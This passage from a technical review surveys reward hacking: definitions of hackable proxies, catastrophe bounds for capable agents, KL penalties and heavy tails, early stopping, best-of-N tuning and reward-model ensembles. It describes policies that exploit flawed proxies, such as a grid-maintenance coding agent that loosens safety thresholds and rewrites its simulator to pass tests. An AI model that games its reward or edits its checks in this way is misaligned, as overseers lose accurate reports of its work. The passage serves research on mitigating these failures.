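A developer could instead require the proxy to be within some distance c of the true reward on every response. The policy that maximises the proxy would then have a true reward at most 2c below that of the best possible policy, because the proxy could overrate the chosen policy by at most c and underrate the best one by at most c. But *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) found that in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations, so no useful c exists.

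### A proxy that is good where the reference policy goes

Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy by how it performs on the reference policy's outputs. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that the reference policy represents the behaviour the designer had in mind, or the behaviour that supplied the reward's training data.

Let r̂ be the proxy reward and r* the true reward. Let m̂ and m* be their averages under the reference policy, and σ̂ and σ* their standard deviations. The proxy qualifies if

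ρ = E[ ((r̂ − m̂)/σ̂) · ((r* − m*)/σ*) ] > 0

where the average is over situations and actions that arise when the reference policy runs. For a language model, these are prompts and responses. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, so the proxy may be badly wrong about things the reference policy rarely does.

Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

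J(π, r*) < J(π_ref, r*)

A proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it ends up below the reference policy in this way. This definition compares the reference policy only with policies that maximise the proxy, while Skalse and colleagues compare every pair of policies. The proxy in the million-to-one example above is hackable even though its correlation is above 0.9999.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Optimising that would lower true reward, but nobody would call it hacking a proxy. The threshold also has a practical justification, because if the optimised policy does worse than the reference policy, the designer would have been better off keeping the reference policy.

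Laidlaw and colleagues checked the definition in five environments. In the traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward increases as total commute time falls, and the proxy is average speed. Cars optimised for the proxy learned to block the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move freely. In the RLHF environment, a gold reward model stands in for the true reward. In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty reduced the true reward. The table gives median true rewards over five runs. The scales differ between environments, but higher is better in all of them.

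| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
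| RLHF | Smaller, less robust reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not run |
| Tomato-watering grid | Rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The RLHF entry is missing because Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could hack the gold model too.

The five cases were chosen because they were known or expected to go wrong, so they can show that the definition fits familiar failures, but not how often correlated proxies fail. The later paper *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still uses the definition, which it describes as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, to prove that a repaired proxy is not hackable.

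The definition leaves out policies that improve on the reference policy but fall far short of what was possible. In the pandemic environment, a policy scoring −12 would not count as hacking because it beats the reference policy's −12.26, although training on the true reward reached −2.65. Laidlaw and colleagues intended this, since they did not want to call a mediocre result hacking. However, a policy can therefore be overoptimised until it loses most of its gains and still not count as hacking. A weak reference policy also lowers the threshold, and because the threshold is an average, better answers to common prompts can offset terrible answers to rare ones.

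The correlation between proxy and true reward can be misleading when it is measured across many prompts. A proxy could correlate with the true reward just by giving higher scores to answers to easy prompts, where most answers are good, while ranking the answers to each prompt at random. Optimising that proxy would not increase the true reward, because the policy chooses answers, not prompts. For RLHF, the correlation among answers to the same prompt is more informative.

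### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

A mediocre chatbot with a flawed reward does limited damage because it can't bring about most of the outcomes that might earn a high reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that can bring them about. It knows its environment fully and chooses whatever policy maximises a proxy that its designer fixed in advance. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning that it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent reached them.

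Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold V†, which lies between two baselines. The upper baseline, V₀, is the best average true reward available from a policy chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but harmless. The lower baseline, V̄, is the average true reward when a fully capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues assume that V̄ is close to zero and far below V₀, since a capable agent with arbitrary aims would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

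Their main theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward to avoid catastrophe:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent pursues an unrelated objective, and D is the KL divergence between two coin flips with those chances of heads. For each outcome, we average over possible environments the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these averages.

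The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If each safe outcome is reachable only one time in a thousand, the proxy has to identify about a thousand of them before one is likely to be reachable. The factor D measures how hard it is to identify each one.

For example, if V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons would need at least 2.3 billion of them. The largest dataset in the experiments by Aouad and colleagues had 300,000 comparisons.

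Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger requirements for a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulation tests, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns and rewrites the simulator. The designer could patch either problem after noticing it, but could not list every possible problem beforehand. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D counts only the bits needed to find some safe outcome, which depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If V̄ + σ̄/2 were one in a million, D would be about 9 bits. D would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. They may be that rare among raw logs, since most possible logs are noise, but this is an assumption about the world.

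The theorem's most questionable assumption, shared with the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A second theorem allows some generalisation by letting outcomes in the same group share a reward, and the same bound holds with p measured for groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay tiny because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together, but this seems doubtful for broad groups. An agent may be unable to produce one exact sequence of logs but almost always able to produce some sequence in which the grid runs normally. If the designer can describe that group, p is close to 1 and the bound drops to a few bits.

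The result also concerns average true reward, which could be low because of a moderate chance of something very bad. It therefore does not establish the high probability of catastrophe that Aouad and colleagues attribute to it. Current RLHF models differ greatly from the theorem's agent because developers train them for a limited time and then freeze them. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

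The two models differ in their starting points. In the scaling-law model, the reference policy earns only an average reward, so moving away from it doesn't put a high reward at risk. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the existing state of the world is much better than a typical outcome the agent could produce, and the proxy doesn't reflect this.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a penalty for moving away from a harmless starting policy can keep the average true reward above V₀. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit achieves this at some penalty strength. The proof requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. It shows that a suitable strength exists, but gives no way to find it without knowing the true reward.

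## Limiting how hard the proxy is optimised

A developer who can't fix the proxy can still optimise it less. The usual ways are to penalise or cap the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, to stop training early, and to use best-of-N with a small N or with a selection rule that favours high-scoring samples without always taking the highest. These methods leave the proxy's errors in place and rely on one or two settings to keep the policy away from them. The best setting depends on the true reward, so the developer needs information beyond the proxy to choose it.

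### KL penalties and caps

With a penalty, the developer chooses the weight λ and finds out afterwards how far the policy has moved. The distance depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. With a cap, the developer sets the maximum distance directly. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this by adjusting λ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. A developer can find a good value for λ or the cap by training at several values and having people or a stronger model judge the results.

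Gao and colleagues ran their gold-model experiment with several penalty weights and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, measured by KL. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. At the same KL, penalised runs had higher proxy scores, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also found that PPO's own limit on how far each update moves the policy from its most recent version seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why.

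### Why one extreme response costs so little KL

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* when a KL penalty can protect against errors in the reward. They wrote the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. The answer depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

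Suppose the reference policy's responses have an average proxy reward of about 0, but with a tiny probability q it writes one with a reward of t. A new policy writes such responses with probability α = 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward is then about 10, whatever t is. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is

KL = α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q))

The second term is small, so the KL divergence is roughly α log(α/q). The response's rarity affects it only through a logarithm, which is multiplied by the small number α.

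| Extreme reward t | New probability α | KL if q = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if q = e^−t (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in proxy reward requires less KL divergence from the original policy as the responses get more extreme. At t = 1,000, the new policy makes a one-in-a-billion response ten million times more likely, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. With the light tail, the divergence approaches 10 nats as t grows. If the reward had a normal distribution, the divergence would keep rising with t.

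Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. A policy with almost no KL divergence can't raise a light-tailed utility by much. For instance, if utility is normally distributed, the bound σ√(2K) from the scaling-law proof allows a gain of at most 0.024 standard deviations in the bottom row of the table. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while utility ends no higher than it started. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

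A larger λ doesn't solve the problem. With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalising constant Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite at every λ, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The outlook is much better if error and utility are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's utility then grows without limit as λ approaches zero, provided utility has no upper limit. With normal distributions, for example, the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(U/λ), which equals exp(V/λ) · exp(X/λ). When V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of V. Utility therefore rises as much as if the developer had optimised V alone with the same λ, but the error adds to the KL divergence. If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1 and λ is 0.5, the mean of each rises by 2 and each contributes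 2 nats of KL divergence.

Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors also lead to different outcomes without a KL penalty. Suppose a system accepts only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, as the threshold keeps rising, average utility returns to its starting level if the error is heavy-tailed and grows without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent.

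### Tail tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, to see which case applies in practice. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

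Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the experiments also included a direct search for token sequences that the Starling reward model would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats, about the same as best-of-N with 1.7 million samples, but its average reward would be only 0.026 higher.

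This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The light-tailed rewards also suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but don't prove it, because heavy tails in the true reward and the error can in principle cancel out.

The assumption that error is independent of utility is a bigger problem, because light-tailed, independent errors could not have produced the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and utility are related, for example because responses with large errors have features that people dislike. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones.

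Unbiased errors would not be enough either. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores almost always come from large errors on mediocre responses, because a large error is much more likely than an equally large utility. As the score threshold rises, average utility stops growing and tends to 1, the top of the mediocre range, because better responses within that range need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0.

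Even with heavy tails, training may find a useful policy. The theorem shows that harmful policies with high scores and low KL exist, but many other policies also score highly. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to rise together, which could let utility rise too. Training also has to discover the extreme responses. A policy that samples a million responses has only about a 0.1% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion response, unless earlier updates have made that response more likely.

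They are more worried about a cap on KL. They argue that once the average reward is large, a policy at its cap gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed case.

### What a given λ costs in true reward

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the effect of a KL penalty on a policy that reaches the exact optimum. For the reward being optimised, the gain over the reference policy is

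gain = λ · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

This follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which implies log(π*/π_ref) = r/λ − log Z. Averaging both sides over π* turns the left side into the first KL divergence, and averaging over π_ref turns it into minus the second. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels log Z. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say this disproves the earlier view that reward grows like √KL. But if rewards are normally distributed, their formula reduces to σ√(2K), which also grows like √KL.

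They derive a second formula for the change in any other reward r′, such as the true one:

change in r′ = Cov(r′, exp(r/λ)/Z)

The covariance is over the reference policy's responses, so a developer with true-reward scores for enough of them could predict the effect of any λ before training. In tests of the formula for a reward model's own score, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of λ needed more. The samples can still miss a rare overrated response, like the one in the earlier million-to-one example.

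Monteiro Paes and colleagues then compare a policy optimised for the proxy with one optimised for the true reward at the same λ. An error of size e on a response changes the weight of that response by a factor of exp(e/λ), so smaller values of λ magnify the proxy's errors exponentially. If both rewards are bounded, the loss in true reward satisfies

loss ≤ C_λ · SD(r*) · √MSE

where SD(r*) is the standard deviation of the true reward and MSE is the proxy's mean squared error, both measured on the reference policy's responses.

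The constant C_λ can be very large. In the million-to-one example, the root mean squared error is 0.002 and the standard deviation of the true reward is 0.5. With λ = 0.05, optimising the proxy loses almost one full point of true reward, so C_λ must be about 1,000 or more. A small mean squared error is therefore reassuring only if λ is fairly large.

The loss doesn't always grow as λ shrinks. If the proxy and the true reward have the same best response, both policies converge on it and the loss disappears. The loss is also measured against a policy that nobody can train, so a large loss doesn't by itself mean that the proxy-trained policy is worse than the reference policy.

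Monteiro Paes and colleagues also assume that the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out over repeated reward-model training runs. This excludes errors that would recur in every run, such as a preference for longer responses that comes from the labellers. They leave these systematic errors to future work.

Their experiments compare three methods with the theoretical maximum reward at each KL, for summarisation and for safety. Best-of-N stayed close to the maximum with N up to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt, fell well short. Since the experiments measured the score being optimised, they show how much each method raises a reward at a given KL, but not whether people would prefer the results.

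### Stopping early

Early stopping limits the number of training steps. A developer who regularly checks the true reward can stop when it peaks. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stopping rule that replaces these checks with an upper limit on how much the proxy and the true reward disagree.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can achieve form a shape with flat faces. For one prompt with three possible responses, the shape is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same response.

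Each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of the shape, and then along the edge. If the policy starts inside the shape and the two rewards' directions are less than 90° apart, both rewards rise at first. After the path turns at an edge, the true reward may start to fall. The risk grows with each turn, because each one takes the path further from the proxy's direction.

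Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible between the two rewards. When the path is at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is at an angle φ + θ to the path, so the true reward starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's rate of increase drops below 50% of its maximum if θ = 30°, or below 17% if θ = 10°.

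Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases when they optimised the proxy fully. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops as soon as any reward function within θ of the proxy might fall, even if most of them would still rise. The loss was smaller when θ was small, but if the developer sets θ too low, the rule may offer no protection.

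Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the reward model's training data or from expert judgements. That would be difficult for a language model, because the angle weights common responses the same as ones the model almost never writes. In the earlier three-response example, proxy and quality have a correlation of 0.82 under the reference policy, but the angle between them is about 104°. By that measure, optimising the proxy should lower quality, even though mild optimisation from the reference policy raised it.

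### A smaller or softer best-of-N

Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before, a limit that a KL penalty doesn't impose. With N = 64, a one-in-a-billion response appears at most 64 times in a billion, however high its score. A KL cap of 0.15 nats allows the same response to appear 1% of the time.

N still has to be small enough to avoid over-optimising the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies how to choose it, for best-of-N and two variants. Soft best-of-N draws N responses and picks one at random, favouring higher scores. A temperature controls how strongly it favours them. At one extreme the pick is completely random, which gives the reference policy, and at the other the method is ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of responses and returns the one with the highest score. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed,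 its KL divergence from the reference policy is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average proxy reward, so it comes close to the KL-penalised optimum without any training.

For best-of-N and best-of-Poisson, the paper proves that the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer therefore has at most one peak to look for, but the theorem assumes that the true reward is a fixed function of the proxy score.

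For example, suppose a response whose proxy score is at percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a true quality of u − 0.5u²⁰. Quality rises until about the 89th percentile and then falls to 0.5 at the very top. Averaging over best-of-N's choices gives

N/(N + 1) − 0.5 · N/(N + 20)

This is 0.476 for N = 1, peaks at 0.746 for N = 8 and drops to 0.509 for N = 1,000. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds such a peak by solving for where the slope is zero.

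HedgeTune needs a one-time calibration on responses with both proxy and true scores. The true scores may come from a reward model that takes more compute to run, or from a language model acting as a judge. The calibration responses must include some near the top of the proxy's ranking. At N = 1,000, the chosen response is typically in the top 0.1% of samples, and 1,000 ordinary samples contain only about one such response.

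In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They then used small reward models trained on a gold model's labels as proxies, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Whenever gold reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased, tuning found the peak. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best setting was the unchanged reference policy. In both tests, the researchers chose the setting using their stand-in for the true reward, so a developer with a less accurate measure should expect a smaller benefit.

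### Do developers still use a KL penalty?

Many developers training models to reason have dropped the KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, kept the penalty but moved it from the reward to the training loss. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication studies, lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the methods and models that omit it, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that keep it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing the penalty as common practice and reports that doing so caused neither overoptimisation nor instability.

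Papers that leave out the KL penalty mostly do so for reasons related to training rather than errors in the reward. In a test in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model until the KL divergence was nearly zero, and a survey notes that progress on a mathematics competition stalled. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) left out the penalty because the policy and the reference model did not both fit in memory.

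Other developers still find the penalty useful. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps it but varies its strength by subject, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses a penalty weight of 0.1 to prevent overoptimisation. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a stronger penalty delayed training collapse but lowered accuracy in mathematics.

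Most of the recipes without a penalty train on problems whose answers a program can check. A learned reward model has more errors to exploit, so the success of these recipes is weak evidence of what would happen with one.

The choice of reference policy matters too. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can stall even with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In its example, the original model produces a best response in at least one of every six attempts on average. During training, average reward rises but the best response becomes extremely rare, and recovering it takes an exponentially large number of steps. The penalty doesn't prevent this because, if it is weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy, it is too weak to keep the best response common. The proposed remedy is to repeatedly replace the reference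 policy with the latest trained policy, which allows a strong penalty at each stage without limiting the final result.

That works well if the reward is correct, as Huang and colleagues assume, but with a flawed proxy it removes the limit the penalty was meant to impose. If each stage reaches its optimum, k stages with weight λ produce the same policy as a single stage with weight λ/k. In the three-response example, one stage at λ = 0.1 improves average quality, but five such stages are equivalent to one at λ = 0.02, where the policy mostly produces the worst response.

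## Combining several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, averaging their scores may partly cancel those mistakes. If the models disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong about it, so the developer can treat the response's combined score with caution. Neither approach helps when all the models make the same mistake, because the mistake remains in the average and causes no disagreement.

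### Rules for combining scores

Suppose J reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, r_J. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning them into one reward:

mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_J)/J

minimum: R = min(r₁, …, r_J)

mean minus variance: R = mean − γ · variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the J scores from their mean, and γ sets how strongly it lowers the combined reward. The second and third rules are forms of pessimism, since they lower a response's reward when differences between its scores indicate uncertainty.

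For example, suppose five models all give response A a score of 1, while four of them give response B 0.5 and the fifth gives it 4. B has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1, so a policy that maximises the mean exploits the fifth model's outlying score. The minimum is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. B's scores have a variance of 1.96, so with γ = 0.5 the third rule gives it 1.2 − 0.98 = 0.22, against 1 for A. Both pessimistic rules therefore choose A. They would be wrong if B were an excellent answer and only the fifth model scored it accurately.

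Taking the minimum also requires the models' scores to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't provide. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, it supplies the minimum for every answer. The mean avoids this problem because it shifts equally for all the answers, so no choice changes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small term to reward-model training that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

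### Ensembles against a gold model

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's gold-model experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, the policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main proxy reward models had 44 million. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, but with different random starting values for the output layer and a different order of examples. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human labellers.

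At N = 12,500, the largest N tested in best-of-N, the ensembles' gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but those that used the mean did overoptimise with noisy labels. These percentages include any decline in the single models' scores after their peak, so a developer who stopped the search at the right N for a single model would gain less by switching to an ensemble.

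Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A small penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final score considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean score, because the policy moved towards responses that some members overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little.

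### Why pretraining seeds matter more than fine-tuning seeds

Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, and the members of Coste's ensembles all started from the same one. To find out how much this limits an ensemble, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which set their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on human comparisons, producing 25 reward models per size for each task.

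The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The 3-billion-parameter models, for example, predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when used for best-of-N selection. When two of these models each picked the best of the same 64 summaries, they agreed 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they did not.

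On average, a reward model gave the summary it ranked highest a score of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave that summary 2.63, and models from other runs gave it 2.35. Measured against models from other runs, models from the same run therefore shared about half of the overrating. This is probably because the comparisons don't determine how to score unusual responses, so each model relies on features it learned in pretraining.

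Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs did better as a result. With the mean rule and N = 64, they won 90.0% of summary comparisons against the reference policy, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for single models. The choice of rule made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, although pessimistic rules did slightly better with the smallest models on summarisation.

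The differences were larger in reinforcement learning. The following scores are for a dialogue task with 220-million-parameter reward models and the mean rule. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same human data.

| KL penalty weight λ | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
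| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three were nearly equal. As the penalty weakened, the ensembles withstood more optimisation, but eventually results worsened even for the one with five pretraining runs. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, both kinds of ensemble kept improving down to the weakest penalty tested, λ = 0.01. This evaluator may have scored the results too highly, though. With a second evaluator, a PaLM 2 language model not trained on the preference data, win rates fell in more cases as KL rose.

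### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every response five times. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' network weights into a single model. If the J models have weights θ₁, …, θ_J, the combined model has weights (θ₁ + … + θ_J)/J.

Averaging the weights of reward models works because networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to be linearly connected, which means that the networks on the straight line between their weights also perform well. Averaging two arbitrary networks would normally produce a useless one. The reward models must therefore share their pretraining, so weight averaging can't use differences in pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. *Rewarded soups* (2023) relies on the same linear connection to blend policies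 trained on different rewards.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compared a related method with weight averaging and ordinary ensembles. They copied some of a reward model's layers into eight parallel versions, called experts, trained them together on comparisons, and merged them back into one network by a weighted average. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, an ensemble of four took 4.04 times as long to score responses as a single model, while the merged model took no longer. Training took about one hour for a single model, two for the merged model and four for the ensemble.

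In PPO runs, the better versions of the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles and the weight-averaged model. In direct comparisons of the trained policies' answers, the best version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. A version with four experts active at a time instead of six lost more often than it won. Gold scores for the merged models still fell after peaking, and all the models were small.

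### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for habits that policies acquired during reinforcement learning and that ensembles failed to prevent. They found five:

- Dialogue answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the human comparisons had this format, whether labellers had preferred them or not. After training, the share was roughly 50% for three of the five members and for the ensemble itself.
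- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied passages from the post that were about twice as long as before.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- They also left out numbers, which made them harder to fault and less informative.

These ensembles had members from different pretraining runs. Ensembles tend to capture uncertainty about borderline cases but underestimate it far from their training data. Here, the policy had moved to a region where all the members extrapolated in the same wrong direction. On the factual-accuracy task, both kinds of ensemble improved only slightly on single models, probably because every member rewarded short summaries.

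The gold-model experiment gave more promising results partly because its label errors were random. Randomly flipped labels produce errors with no consistent direction, which may affect models with different seeds differently. Real labellers and pretrained models also have consistent biases, which every model in the ensemble can learn.

### Shared and member-specific error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out exactly what an ensemble can and can't correct. Put the models' scores on a common scale and write model j's score for a response as

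r_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the true reward, c is an error common to all the models, and u_j is an error specific to model j. Suppose that c and the u_j are independent of one another and average zero over the responses that the policy produces for a prompt. The error of the ensemble's mean then has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the J scores, is

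Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Adding models reduces only the second part of the error, u, which varies between models. Disagreement also depends only on u, and not on the shared error c, so low disagreement does not guarantee accuracy. For example, five models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1 have a disagreement of 0.08, but the error variance of their mean is 1.02. Five models with Var(c) = 0.05 and Var(u) = 1 disagree ten times as much, but the error variance of their mean is only 0.25.

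The pessimistic rules don't remove an error shared by all the reward models either. Adding the same error c to every score raises the minimum by c and leaves the variance unchanged, so the combined score is off by c under all three rules.

If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the formula for the error variance of the mean becomes

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

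With J independent models it would be σ²/J. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that would do as well, which is the effective size of the ensemble:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Averaging ten reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces error variance only as much as averaging 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. The standard deviation of the error is 74% of a single model's, and adding more such models cannot reduce it below 71%.

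| Members | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Lowering the correlation between members' errors helps far more than adding members, which fits the advantage of varied pretraining. But even different models can have highly correlated errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 result by Kohli, who found that nine leading language models from seven families, acting as judges, amounted to about two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

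### How much of the error a search can exploit

Variance describes the error on a typical response, but best-of-N tends to select responses with extreme errors. Suppose the error of the ensemble's mean on a candidate response has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The argument behind the data limit in the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, applied to N errors instead of the rewards in the data, shows that the largest error is on average at most √(2v log N). The ensemble therefore overrates the selected response by at most this much on average, apart from any error shared by every response to the prompt, which does not affect the selection.

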